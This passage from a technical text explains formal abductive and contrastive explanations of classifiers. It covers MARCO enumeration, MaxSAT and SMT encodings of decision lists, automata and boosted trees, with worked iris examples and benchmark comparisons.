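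When the search ends, the lists contain every AXp and every CXp. Any AXp hits all the listed CXps, so it contains a minimal hitting set of them. Since the search has found nothing further, that hitting set contains a reported AXp. One AXp cannot properly contain another, so the two AXps are the same. If a CXp Y were missing, no listed CXp would lie inside Y, so the features outside Y would hit every listed CXp and therefore contain a reported AXp. Y would share no feature with that AXp, which contradicts the duality requirement that every CXp hit every AXp.

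### Choosing the proposals with MaxSAT

The program also needs a way to find minimal hitting sets, and this is the first use of MaxSAT solvers in the field. For each feature i there is a variable hᵢ, which is true if the proposal contains i. A hard clause for each known CXp requires the proposal to hit it, and a hard clause for each known AXp prevents the proposal from containing it. The soft clauses "not h₁" to "not h₅" favour leaving features out. After the program reports {3}, the hard clauses are

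(h₁ or h₃), (h₂ or h₃) and (not h₃).

Satisfying the hard clauses requires h₁ and h₂ to be true, and the solver leaves out 4 and 5 to satisfy the remaining soft clauses. Once {1, 2} passes, the program adds (not h₁ or not h₂). The hard clauses now contradict one another, so the run ends.

A MaxSAT solver satisfies as many soft clauses as possible, so each proposal is a smallest set of features that meets the hard clauses. Every AXp must hit all the CXps found so far, so none can have fewer features than the smallest set that does. The first proposal to pass is therefore a smallest AXp, which is {3} in the run above. If the program continues, it finds the remaining AXps in order of size.

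Marques-Silva gives a version that stops at the first proposal that passes. After each counterexample, it requires later proposals to contain at least one of the changed features, without first reducing those features to a CXp. This is valid because every AXp must also hit every weak CXp. Skipping the reduction saves entailment checks, but it may take more rounds because larger sets are easier to hit. Each round involves only two solver calls, but there can be exponentially many rounds before a proposal passes.

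### Why the CXps come more easily

A program can list CXps without looking for AXps at all. It finds one, adds a clause that blocks it and asks again. After finding {1, 3}, for example, it requires that x₁ or x₃ keep its value from v:

(x₁ = 1 or x₃ = 1).

Class plus requires x₃ ≠ 1, so x₁ must now be 1 and x₂ must change, which gives the CXp {2, 3}. The program then adds (x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 1). No input of class plus satisfies all the constraints, so the list of CXps is complete.

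No similar clause makes a solver return another AXp. Any solution the solver finds is an input, and the features on which that input differs from v contain a CXp. An AXp corresponds to the absence of any solution, which the solver can establish only for a set the program has already chosen. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, no known algorithm lists AXps directly, so every known algorithm uses CXps to find them.

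One could list every CXp and then compute the hitting sets, but the program would report no AXp until it had found every CXp, which could take a long time if there are many. MARCO reports AXps as it finds them, so it gives useful results even if stopped early.

Stopping early is sometimes unavoidable, however fast the solver, because there may be exponentially many explanations. Consider 40 binary features in 20 pairs, and a classifier that gives class 1 if both features in at least one pair are 1, and class 0 otherwise. For the input with all zeros, the CXps are the 20 pairs. An AXp must contain one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, AXps. For the input with all ones, there are 20 AXps and 1,048,576 CXps.

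### Decision lists as clauses

To explain a decision list with thousands of rules, a program has to derive the condition for another class automatically. Marques-Silva's encoding, a streamlined version of one from 2021, uses three groups of variables:

- lᵢ is true exactly when feature i has its value from v.
- tⱼ is true exactly when the condition of rule j holds.
- fⱼ, for each rule j that gives another class, is true exactly when tⱼ is true and tₖ is false for every earlier rule k that gives class c.

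The hard clauses contain these definitions and require at least one fⱼ to be true. The soft clauses are the lᵢ. The definition of fⱼ can ignore earlier rules that give another class, because the class still changes if one of them applies instead.

For the three-rule list, the definitions are

t₁ ↔ (l₁ and l₂), t₂ ↔ not l₃, f₂ ↔ (t₂ and not t₁),

and f₂ must be true, since only the middle rule gives plus. Substituting leaves two hard clauses, (not l₃) and (not l₁ or not l₂), which together are the condition for plus that was easy to read off by hand.

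A feature with more than two values needs a variable for each value and clauses that make exactly one of them true. The simplest way uses one clause to require at least one value and a clause for each pair of values to prevent both from being true. That takes four clauses for three values and 4,951 for a hundred.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested their 2021 encoding on 360 decision lists, trained on 72 datasets with the rule learner CN2. The lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules. The largest formula had nearly four million clauses, partly because they deliberately used the pairwise clauses to test the solver. On a laptop, with a limit of 30 minutes per list, they found every explanation of every instance for all 360 lists. This was encouraging because finding even one AXp is NP-hard, but all the features were categorical, and a decision list is simple compared with a large tree ensemble.

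They compared three methods: listing CXps directly, running MARCO as above, and running it with the roles of AXps and CXps exchanged. Direct listing was fastest for most of the decision lists but slowed down on some, perhaps because the blocking clauses accumulated. MARCO with AXps as the proposals did best overall.

Most instances had a single AXp and several CXps. Duality explains this, because if {1, 2, 3} is the only AXp, the CXps are {1}, {2} and {3}. Duality also fits the measured sizes, as the average CXp for an instance never had more than 2.8 features, while the average AXp had up to 15.8.

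In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues measured how many solver calls it takes to list every explanation for a harder kind of classifier, one that adds up the scores of many decision trees. On six datasets, the average ranged from 16 calls per instance, for a dataset of loans, to 748, for a dataset of German credit applicants. Most of that difference comes from the number of explanations. The loan decisions had about four each and the German ones about 126, so each explanation took roughly four to six calls. The most calls for any single German applicant was 7,829.

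### Automata and temporal formulas

MARCO does not depend on how a classifier works, so any procedure that can perform the entailment check can replace the SAT solver. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies MARCO to finite automata. A finite automaton reads a word one character at a time, moves between states according to fixed rules, and accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. Programs use automata for tasks such as searching text and detecting malicious network traffic.

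Each position in the word is a feature, and its value is the character there. The entailment check tests whether the automaton gives the same answer for every word of the same length that keeps the fixed characters. If the automaton is deterministic, meaning that the current state and the next character determine the next state, the check takes polynomial time.

One of their automata accepts "b" followed by one or more "c"s and "abc" followed by one or more "d"s, among other patterns. It rejects "accc". Changing position 1 gives "bccc", and changing positions 2 and 4 gives "abcd". The automaton accepts both, so the CXps are {1} and {2, 4}, and the AXps are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. The researchers trace this example with the roles exchanged, so the program proposes hitting sets of the AXps found so far and tests whether each is a CXp. It proposes the empty set, {1}, {4} and {2, 4}, and then stops.

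Following an automaton's states can give a misleading explanation of its decision. In one example, the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in position 3, so that letter alone is enough to explain why it accepts "bbbbb". Its states suggest that the first two letters are the reason, because it reaches an accepting state after reading them and stays there.

The researchers also tried a warm start, in which the program first finds all CXps of size one and adds them to the list before MARCO begins. This helped a lot on an automaton with 30,590 states that combined 98 patterns for detecting attacks on file transfers. It also helped with real DNA sequences, but not with paths through mazes.

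The program often could not list every explanation because there were too many. On randomly generated patterns, when the program proposed AXps, the runs for rejected words that hit the ten-minute limit had found about 540 CXps and 52,000 AXps on average. When it proposed CXps, such runs had found only one CXp and 254 AXps. Neither direction is always preferable, though, since proposing CXps worked better on some of the hardest problems in other tests.

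*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) uses MARCO for formulas about the order of events. Such a formula might require a delivery robot to charge at the step after every low-battery signal. A trace records which events happen at each step, and the features are the yes/no facts it contains, such as "low battery at step 2". If a trace has only two steps, that fact alone is an AXp for the violation, because there is no third step at which the robot could charge.

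They used a solver for answer set programming, a language of logical rules, instead of a plain SAT solver. They tested it on 3,422 problems from six real event logs, including one of hospital patients with sepsis. With ten seconds per problem, the program found every explanation for about 30% of them. On average, it found the first AXp in about 0.09 seconds and the first CXp in about one second. For 155 problems, it found many AXps but no CXp before time ran out.

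They also constructed a case with far more CXps than AXps. The formula contains N rules of the form "if aᵢ happens, bᵢ must happen at the next step", and the trace breaks all of them. There are N AXps, each consisting of the presence of one aᵢ and the absence of the matching bᵢ. Repairing the trace requires removing aᵢ or adding bᵢ for every rule, so there are 2ᴺ CXps. Within the same ten seconds, MARCO listed all 4,096 CXps for N = 12, while a version that listed only CXps got no further than N = 10. An earlier tool that tries sets of changes in order of size could not find any CXps beyond N = 4.

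## Boosted trees encoded for an SMT solver

For boosted trees, the entailment check involves arithmetic because the predicted class depends on sums of scores from many decision trees. Training adds trees in rounds, and each round's trees compensate for the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree belongs to one class, and an input follows a single path through it to a leaf that holds a positive or negative score. The classifier sums the scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest total.

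### Six trees for three species of iris

*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example made with XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees. The model classifies an iris as setosa, versicolor or virginica by its sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width, in that order. Each species has two trees. Trees 1 to 3 come from the first round of training and trees 4 to 6 from the second. The table lists every path and the score at its end.

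| Species | Conditions on the path | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa (trees 1, 4) | petal length < 2.45 | 0.42762 | 0.29522 |
| | petal length ≥ 2.45 | −0.21853 | −0.19674 |
| Versicolor (trees 2, 5) | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length < 3 | −0.21356 | −0.18999 |
| | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length ≥ 3 | −0.03830 | −0.02829 |
| | sepal width < 2.95, petal width < 1.7 | 0.36131 | |
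| | sepal width < 2.95, petal width ≥ 1.7 | −0.18947 | |
| | sepal width < 2.95, petal length < 4.85 | | 0.27994 |
| | sepal width < 2.95, petal length ≥ 4.85 | | −0.11330 |
| Virginica (trees 3, 6) | petal length < 4.75 | −0.21869 | −0.19776 |
| | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width < 1.7 | 0.08182 | 0.08067 |
| | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width ≥ 1.7 | 0.42282 | 0.30170 |

Some cells are empty because the two versicolor trees differ. For narrow sepals, tree 2 then tests petal width, while tree 5 tests petal length.

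The flower (5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2) gets these totals:

- setosa: 0.42762 + 0.29522 = 0.72284
- versicolor: −0.21356 − 0.18999 = −0.40355
- virginica: −0.21869 − 0.19776 = −0.41645

The model therefore predicts setosa, and petal length alone is an AXp. Fixing it at 1.4 fixes the totals for setosa and virginica, regardless of the other measurements. Versicolor's total can rise only to 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125, which is below setosa's 0.72284. If petal length alone changes to 5, virginica has the highest total, 0.16249, so petal length alone is also a CXp. Every AXp must therefore contain petal length, so there is no other AXp.

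The guarantee covers every petal length below 2.45, because the trees test only which side of a threshold a value lies on. The thresholds split petal length into five intervals and petal width and sepal width into two each, and no tree tests sepal length. The model therefore distinguishes at most 20 combinations of intervals, few enough to check by hand.

A flower with measurements (6.5, 3.0, 5.5, 1.8) is classified as virginica, with a total of 0.72452. Fixing petal length alone at 5.5 does not guarantee virginica, because versicolor has the higher total, 0.24801 to 0.16249, when sepal width is below 2.95 and petal width is below 1.7. Also fixing either width does guarantee it. The AXps are therefore {petal length, sepal width} and {petal length, petal width}. The CXps are {petal length} and {sepal width, petal width}, so changing one width alone never changes the class.

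This flower also shows that adding up the best leaf of each tree can overestimate a class's maximum score. With petal length at 5.5, the highest score for versicolor is 0.36131 in tree 2 and −0.02829 in tree 5, which add up to 0.33302. But tree 2 gives its highest score only to narrow sepals and tree 5 only to wide ones, so no flower can get both, and the true maximum is 0.24801.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, describe a method by Gilles Audemard and colleagues that drops a feature whenever such bounds guarantee the class without it. The method runs in polynomial time and needs no solver. Its result is always a weak AXp, but may contain features that an exact check would drop. Izza and colleagues recommend it as a preliminary step, which typically saves a few seconds.

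### The constraints

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, translated boosted trees into SMT formulas to explain them. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) presents a separate translation for checking whether small changes to an input can change the class.

The formula for explanations reproduces the calculation of the scores for an unknown input x. Each threshold gets a Boolean variable that is true exactly when the input is below it. The iris model needs six:

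p₁ ↔ (x₃ < 2.45), p₂ ↔ (x₃ < 3), p₃ ↔ (x₃ < 4.75), p₄ ↔ (x₃ < 4.85),

s ↔ (x₂ < 2.95), w ↔ (x₄ < 1.7).

Each tree t gets a real variable rₜ for its score, and each path gets an implication from its conditions to the score at its leaf. Tree 5 has four paths:

(s and p₄) → r₅ = 0.27994

(s and not p₄) → r₅ = −0.11330

(not s and p₂) → r₅ = −0.18999

(not s and not p₂) → r₅ = −0.02829

Every input satisfies the conditions of exactly one of these paths, so r₅ always has a single value. The six trees together need 18 implications. Each class then gets a variable for its total:

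v₁ = r₁ + r₄, v₂ = r₂ + r₅, v₃ = r₃ + r₆.

The last constraint requires a change of class. For a flower that the model calls setosa, it is

v₂ ≥ v₁ or v₃ ≥ v₁.

This check counts a tie as a change of class. If the classifier breaks ties in favour of the original class, the check may keep a feature it could have dropped, but it never accepts a set that doesn't guarantee the class.

A categorical feature such as occupation gets one variable per value, as in the encoding of decision lists.

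To check whether {petal length} is a weak AXp for the setosa flower, a program adds x₃ = 1.4 to the formula and calls the solver. This makes p₁ to p₄ true, which gives v₁ = 0.72284 and v₃ = −0.41645. Since v₃ is less than v₁, the formula can be satisfied only if v₂ ≥ v₁. The variables s and w are still free, but v₂ is 0.64125 if both are true, 0.09047 if only s is true and −0.40355 if s is false. All three values are below v₁, so the formula is unsatisfiable and {petal length} is a weak AXp.

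### Why a pit viper is a reptile

The 2019 paper applies the encoding to a model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has one tree with a single test, and "yes" and "no" lead directly to scores:

| Class | Test | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
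| Invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The trees test only seven of the dataset's 17 features, so a program can discard the other ten before it calls the solver. For a bear, deletion leaves only the feature "milk". Milk gives "mammal" a score of 0.3615, and no other class can score more than 0.2853.

A pit viper is venomous and has a tail and a backbone, but no feathers, milk, fins or legs. The model classifies it as a reptile, and Ignatiev and colleagues give an AXp that leaves out venom, the only feature the reptile tree tests, and contains the other six features. Each of the six rules out one rival class, and together they hold every other class's score to −0.0537 or less, so "reptile" wins even with the lower of its two possible scores, −0.0445.

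A second AXp contains venom instead of the tail. Venom raises the reptile score to 0.0290, which exceeds the 0.0079 that "amphibian" would get if the animal had no tail. With several classes, an AXp may therefore consist mostly or entirely of reasons why other classes score lower, and it can be long even when every tree is trivial.

### Every explanation for six datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues used this encoding in their 2020 experiment, discussed in the previous section. They trained an XGBoost model for each of the six datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three. Using more or deeper trees did not significantly improve accuracy. The SMT solver Z3 checked entailment, and the MaxSAT solver RC2 computed the hitting sets that the enumeration algorithm tests.

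The Adult model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the Lending model predicts whether a loan on the Lending Club website will turn out bad. Recidivism concerns people released from North Carolina prisons, Compas concerns how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend, and German concerns credit risk. Spambase separates spam from other email, and the researchers reduced it to the ten most influential words to keep the computation manageable.

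In the table, calls, times, and numbers of explanations are averages per instance, with the longest time in brackets. Sizes are the average number of features per explanation.

| Dataset | Features | Instances | Calls | Seconds | AXps | AXp size | CXps | CXp size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 5,579 | 88.4 | 1.4 (13.1) | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Lending | 9 | 4,414 | 15.8 | 0.1 (0.8) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
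| Recidivism | 15 | 3,696 | 157.4 | 1.0 (8.9) | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 |
| Compas | 11 | 778 | 27.3 | 0.1 (0.5) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| German | 21 | 1,000 | 748.2 | 16.9 (193.0) | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 |
| Spambase | 10 | 2,344 | 75.2 | 2.9 (23.1) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 |

The program found every explanation for all 17,811 instances, using about 2.1 million solver calls and just under ten hours of computing. Explaining the German applicants took nearly half of that time, although they made up only 6% of the instances. Ignatiev and colleagues say that listing all the explanations of an instance takes at most a couple of seconds on average. That fairly describes the other datasets, but the German average was 17 seconds, and one applicant took more than three minutes.

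Spambase took almost three times as long as Recidivism, although it has fewer features and needed about half as many calls per instance. The number of features therefore does not fully explain the differences in time. Dividing total time by total calls gives about 39 milliseconds per call for Spambase and 6 for Recidivism. Calls for Spambase may take longer because its word frequencies give the trees many possible thresholds, whereas a categorical feature has only a few values.

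On all six datasets, CXps were shorter than AXps but more numerous. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer CXps because short explanations are easier to interpret, and note that many CXps had only one feature. Even a complete list of CXps tends to be shorter than a complete list of AXps. For an average German applicant, the CXp list would contain roughly 240 features, counting repeats, compared with roughly 440 for the AXp list.

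Few people would read 59 AXps for one credit decision, so a program might show only the smallest. The 2019 paper compared smallest AXps with those found by deletion, on five of the six datasets and with models of the same size. On German, AXps found by deletion had 9.0 features on average and took about 8 seconds to find, while the smallest had 6.3 features and took about 63 seconds. On Lending, both kinds averaged 1.4 features, so searching for the smallest made almost no difference to their length.

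### Why the sums are slow

The SMT encoding is slow on harder datasets. In tests by Izza and colleagues on datasets with up to 64 features and 11 classes, finding a single AXp took 16.7 seconds on average, but it could take 24 minutes on the texture dataset, which has 40 features and 11 classes. Times also varied widely between instances of the same dataset, even with the same classifier.

Ignatiev and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the long sums. An implication determines rₜ only when every condition on its path holds. Until then, rₜ can be any real number, so the arithmetic part of the solver can't rule out a high total for a rival class. In the iris example, it could reject versicolor only after both versicolor trees had reached a leaf. With 50 trees per class, the solver may have to fix a leaf in every tree before it can show that the total is too low.

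SAT and SMT solvers normally save time by deriving from each failure a new clause that rules out other attempts that would fail for the same reason. With boosted trees, the reason usually involves many trees, so the clause rules out relatively few other attempts. Fifty trees with eight leaves each have 8⁵⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 10⁴⁵. Many are impossible because their conditions contradict one another, but far too many remain to try one by one.

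Izza and colleagues also tried CPLEX, a MILP solver built for optimisation, on the SMT encoding, but Z3 was much faster. They argue that MILP solvers suit neural networks better than tree ensembles, because tree ensembles produce many true/false variables.

Z3 did better on CXps, especially for two-class datasets where changing a single feature was often enough to change the class. Izza and colleagues, discussing random forests with weighted votes, attribute this to Z3's ability to reuse the input from one successful search in the next. The search for an AXp includes many checks that find no input, and these often force the solver to start again.

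True/false variables are enough to describe which leaf an input reaches, so only the totals of the leaf scores require real arithmetic. A MaxSAT solver can treat the leaf scores as weights on soft clauses, which makes finding an AXp five to ten times faster on average.

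## Boosted trees encoded for a MaxSAT solver

The SMT encoding needs real arithmetic because it states the comparison between two classes as a constraint, such as v₂ ≥ v₁. In 2022, Ignatiev and colleagues removed that constraint and turned the comparison into something to maximise. For a predicted class c, a rival class r and a set X of fixed features, the solver has to

maximise (total score of r) − (total score of c), over all inputs that agree with v on X.

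If the maximum is negative, r scores lower than c on every such input. X is a weak AXp exactly when the maximum is negative for every rival class. A model with K classes therefore needs up to K − 1 maximisations per entailment check, whereas a single SMT call covers all the rivals. The check fails as soon as one rival has a maximum of zero or more, since a tie again counts as a change of class, and the program can then skip the remaining rivals.

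### The iris model without arithmetic

The hard clauses describe which leaf an input reaches in each tree. For the iris model, the six threshold variables are those of the SMT encoding: p₁ to p₄ for the petal-length thresholds in increasing order, s for narrow sepals and w for narrow petals. In the SMT formula, arithmetic ensured that a petal shorter than 2.45 was also shorter than 3. A MaxSAT solver has only true/false variables, so the encoding must add this ordering as clauses:

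p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃, p₃ → p₄.

Five more variables stand for the intervals between the thresholds:

q₁ ↔ p₁, q₂ ↔ (not p₁ and p₂), q₃ ↔ (not p₂ and p₃), q₄ ↔ (not p₃ and p₄), q₅ ↔ not p₄.

The program fixes petal length at 1.4 by making q₁ true. The two widths have one threshold each, so they need only one variable each, s and w. Sepal length needs no variable because no tree tests it.

Each leaf gets a variable that is true exactly when the input reaches that leaf. XGBoost trees often share paths, and a shared path needs only one variable. For example, both setosa trees split only at a petal length of 2.45. With this sharing, the 18 leaves of the six trees need 11 variables. Where a path occurs in both rounds of training, the score in the table is the sum of the two leaf scores.

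| Variable | True exactly when | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | p₁ | setosa | 0.72284 |
| t₂ | not p₁ | setosa | −0.41527 |
| t₃ | p₃ | virginica | −0.41645 |
| t₄ | not p₃ and w | virginica | 0.16249 |
| t₅ | not p₃ and not w | virginica | 0.72452 |
| t₆ | s and w | versicolor | 0.36131 |
| t₇ | s and not w | versicolor | −0.18947 |
| t₈ | s and p₄ | versicolor | 0.27994 |
| t₉ | s and not p₄ | versicolor | −0.11330 |
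| t₁₀ | not s and p₂ | versicolor | −0.40355 |
| t₁₁ | not s and not p₂ | versicolor | −0.06659 |

The last hard clauses require exactly one leaf per tree. In tree 2, for instance, exactly one of t₆, t₇, t₁₀ and t₁₁ must be true.

The scores appear only as weights on soft clauses. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, versicolor's total minus setosa's is

0.36131t₆ − 0.18947t₇ + 0.27994t₈ − 0.11330t₉ − 0.40355t₁₀ − 0.06659t₁₁ − 0.72284t₁ + 0.41527t₂.

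Soft clauses need positive weights, so the encoding replaces each penalty for a true variable with a reward for a false one, minus a constant:

−0.72284t₁ = 0.72284(not t₁) − 0.72284.

This gives eight soft clauses:

- t₂ (0.41527), t₆ (0.36131), t₈ (0.27994)
- not t₁ (0.72284), not t₁₀ (0.40355), not t₇ (0.18947), not t₉ (0.11330), not t₁₁ (0.06659)

The constants add up to 1.49575, and the program subtracts this sum from the weight of the satisfied clauses to get the difference between the two totals. Without the subtraction, no maximum could be negative, and every check would fail.

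### Two checks on the setosa flower

The flower (5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2) has class setosa. To test whether petal length alone guarantees this, the program makes q₁ true and leaves everything else free. Then t₁ is true and t₂ is false, whatever the widths. The solver does best by making s and w true, which reaches the leaves t₆ and t₈. The satisfied clauses then weigh 1.41416, and the maximum is

1.41416 − 1.49575 = −0.08159.

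Versicolor therefore always scores at least 0.08159 less than setosa. The same calculation for virginica, with its own soft clauses, gives a maximum of −1.13929. Both maxima are negative, so {petal length} is a weak AXp.

To test whether petal length is needed, the program frees it and fixes the other three features. The sepals are now wide and the petals narrow, so only the interval for petal length is left to choose:

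| Petal length | Versicolor | Setosa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.45 | −0.40355 | 0.72284 | −1.12639 |
| 2.45 to 3 | −0.40355 | −0.41527 | 0.01172 |
| 3 or more | −0.06659 | −0.41527 | 0.34868 |

The maximum is 0.34868, so the other three features do not guarantee setosa and petal length has to stay.

Every petal length from 3 upwards gives this maximum, so the solver might return 4, which the model classifies as versicolor, or 5, which it classifies as virginica. Ignatiev and colleagues state that an input that attains a non-negative maximum belongs to the rival class, but with three or more classes it may belong to yet another one. This does not affect the entailment check, since the flower is no longer setosa in either case, but it would matter for a CXp aimed specifically at versicolor.

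### How a core-guided solver finds the maximum

If all eight soft clauses for versicolor could hold at once, its score would exceed setosa's by 1.05652. Each clause that fails lowers this difference by its weight, so maximising the difference means minimising the total weight of the clauses that fail.

A core-guided MaxSAT solver first runs a SAT solver on all the clauses, hard and soft. If they cannot all be satisfied, the SAT solver returns an unsatisfiable core, in which at least one soft clause must fail. The MaxSAT solver adds the smallest soft-clause weight in the core to a running total, relaxes the core so that one of its soft clauses may fail, and runs the SAT solver again. Once the formula is satisfiable, the total is the minimum possible weight of failed soft clauses. *Incremental Cardinality Constraints for MaxSAT* (2014) describes an early version by Zhaohui Fu and Sharad Malik,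 which relaxes a soft clause only when it appears in a core.

On the second check above, the solver could proceed like this:

| Soft clauses in the core | Why they cannot all hold | Added cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₆ | the sepals are wide | 0.36131 | 0.36131 |
| t₈ | the sepals are wide | 0.27994 | 0.64125 |
| not t₁₀, not t₁₁ | wide sepals lead to one of these leaves | 0.06659 | 0.70784 |
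| no core left | | | 0.70784 |

Subtracting the cost from 1.05652 gives 0.34868, as before.

For the core with two clauses, the solver adds only the smaller weight, because it has not yet established which clause will fail. The clause "not t₁₀" keeps the rest of its weight, 0.33696, which the solver would also have to add if this clause failed. Choosing a clause to give up straight away could be a mistake. In the earlier example with the soft clauses a, b and c, giving up b and c loses a total weight of 2, while giving up a loses only 1.

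Ignatiev and colleagues used the solver RC2, which uses the OLL algorithm. For each core, OLL creates new variables that count how many of its clauses fail, and adds a soft clause that allows at most one failure. If that soft clause appears in a later core, OLL allows for two failures, and so on. The researchers credit these variables for much of the method's efficiency. A single counting variable summarises what happens at several leaves, so a clause learned from one failure can rule out many combinations of leaves at once, an ability the SMT solver lacked.

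According to *Anytime answer set optimization via unsatisfiable core shrinking* (2016), the main drawback of OLL is that it may add constraints that differ only slightly from existing ones.

### Making thousands of calls affordable

With 40 features and 11 classes, finding one AXp by deletion can take 400 maximisations, and each may involve many SAT calls. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore made four changes to RC2. They knew of only two MaxSAT solvers that accepted real-valued weights, and only RC2 was core-guided.

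The program creates one solver per rival class at the start and keeps it for the whole run. Only the set of fixed features changes between checks. The program passes these features to the solver as assumptions, which are temporary facts such as q₁ that hold for one call. Clauses that the solver learns in one call remain valid in the next, so it doesn't have to derive them again.

Assumptions also show which features a successful check used. Suppose all four features of the setosa flower are fixed and the solver finds that "not t₁" and t₂ must both fail. These two cores depend only on petal length, and their cost of 1.13811 exceeds 1.05652, so versicolor cannot win. Petal length alone also rules out virginica. The program can then drop the other three features without testing them one by one.

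Another change lets the solver reuse the cores themselves. The core that contains only t₆ depends on the sepals being wide. If a later check still fixes sepal width at 3.5, the solver can add 0.36131 to the cost immediately and skip a SAT call. A core may also depend on earlier cores through the counting variables. The program records these dependencies as clauses in a separate SAT solver, which uses simple propagation to find which old cores still apply and in what order.

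Differing weights can also slow the solver. When the clauses in a core have different weights, the solver subtracts the smallest weight from each of them, and the clauses with weight left over can appear in more cores. Leaf scores are nearly all different, so this can repeat many times. A common remedy is stratification, which divides the soft clauses into levels by weight. The solver starts with the heaviest clauses and adds the lighter ones level by level. But one existing way of choosing the levels was too strict for tree ensembles, and another failed because almost every clause had a different weight.

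Ignatiev and colleagues instead group weights by distance. Going from the heaviest to the lightest, a weight joins the current level if it is closer to the average of that level than to the average of all the lighter weights. Otherwise it starts a new level. Their example uses the five soft clauses for virginica against setosa, and Ignatiev and colleagues worked through the arithmetic in their conference slides:

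| Weight | Distance to current level | Distance to lighter weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72452 | | | starts level 1 |
| 0.72284 | 0.00168 | 0.39144 | joins level 1 |
| 0.41645 | 0.30723 | 0.12757 | starts level 2 |
| 0.41527 | 0.00118 | 0.25278 | joins level 2 |
| 0.16249 | 0.25337 | 0.16249 | starts level 3 |

No weight is lighter than 0.16249, so the last comparison uses zero.

The remaining change stops the solver early. An entailment check depends only on the sign of the maximum, so computing the exact value is often unnecessary. The running cost can only rise, and once it exceeds the largest conceivable difference, 1.05652 for versicolor, the maximum must be negative. The paper gives the threshold as the rival's highest possible total, 0.64125 for versicolor. Taken literally, that is too low, because in the second check the cost reaches 0.70784 and the maximum is still positive.

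The solver can also stop early when a check will fail. Each time it finishes a level, it has a concrete input, and the program can calculate the difference between the totals for that input. If the difference is zero or more, the fixed features do not guarantee the class. Suppose the solver is comparing virginica with setosa while only petal length is free, and after the first level it has an input with a petal length of 5. Virginica then leads by 0.57776, and the solver can skip the other two levels.

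### The comparison on 21 datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features and 2 to 11 classes. Each XGBoost model had 50 trees per class, with a depth of three or four. The team used a laptop and set no time limit, explaining up to 200 instances per dataset and 3,665 in all. For each instance, the MaxSAT and SMT programs computed the same AXp. The team also ran the sampling tool Anchor on the same instances with its default settings.

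| | Average seconds | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSAT | 3.183 | 41.8 |
| SMT | 16.672 | 1,481.7 |
| Anchor | 10.225 | 507.9 |

MaxSAT was faster even though its formulas were much larger. For the texture dataset, the SMT encoding averaged 2,073 variables and 4,576 constraints, while the MaxSAT encoding averaged 8,093 variables and 82,625 clauses.

Three datasets (texture, vowel and spambase) account for about four-fifths of the total time of both formal methods. Without them, the averages fall to roughly 0.8 seconds for MaxSAT and 3.4 for SMT. MaxSAT is therefore also faster on average across the easier datasets, but its advantage varies a great deal. Overall, SMT takes 5.2 times as long as MaxSAT, at the low end of the researchers' estimate of five to ten. The ratio is below five on at least 12 of the 21 datasets, and the two methods take almost the same time on the wine and thyroid datasets.

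The table below gives average times in seconds, with the longest in brackets. The last column shows how often each method was the fastest.

| Dataset | Features, classes | MaxSAT | SMT | Anchor | Fastest: MaxSAT / SMT / Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 21, 3 | 0.11 (0.49) | 0.13 (2.78) | 2.78 (23.46) | 20% / 80% / 0% |
| wine-recognition | 13, 3 | 0.09 (0.14) | 0.11 (0.43) | 1.75 (3.45) | 54% / 42% / 0% |
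| zoo | 16, 7 | 0.02 (0.08) | 0.63 (2.07) | 1.54 (2.38) | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| pendigits | 16, 10 | 3.99 (5.57) | 29.45 (125.78) | 13.92 (51.36) | 99% / 0% / 1% |
| spambase | 57, 2 | 10.13 (41.87) | 42.78 (439.87) | 6.74 (27.26) | 42% / 10% / 48% |
| vowel | 13, 11 | 11.94 (17.62) | 60.50 (464.07) | 11.85 (21.42) | 42% / 2% / 56% |
| texture | 40, 11 | 24.68 (40.57) | 150.86 (1,481.71) | 51.46 (507.89) | 52% / 1% / 48% |

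SMT was faster on 80% of the thyroid instances, but its average time there was slightly worse because a few instances took much longer. More generally, SMT was often faster on easy instances, which either method solves in a fraction of a second, but MaxSAT had the lower average time on every dataset. When decisions must be explained on demand, MaxSAT's shorter worst case may matter more than the average.

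Anchor was slower than MaxSAT on most of these datasets, though on average it was faster for spambase and slightly faster for vowel. The times are not fully comparable, because Anchor's explanations are not proved correct and can be wrong. Even so, the results contradict the common assumption that sampling must be much faster than proof.

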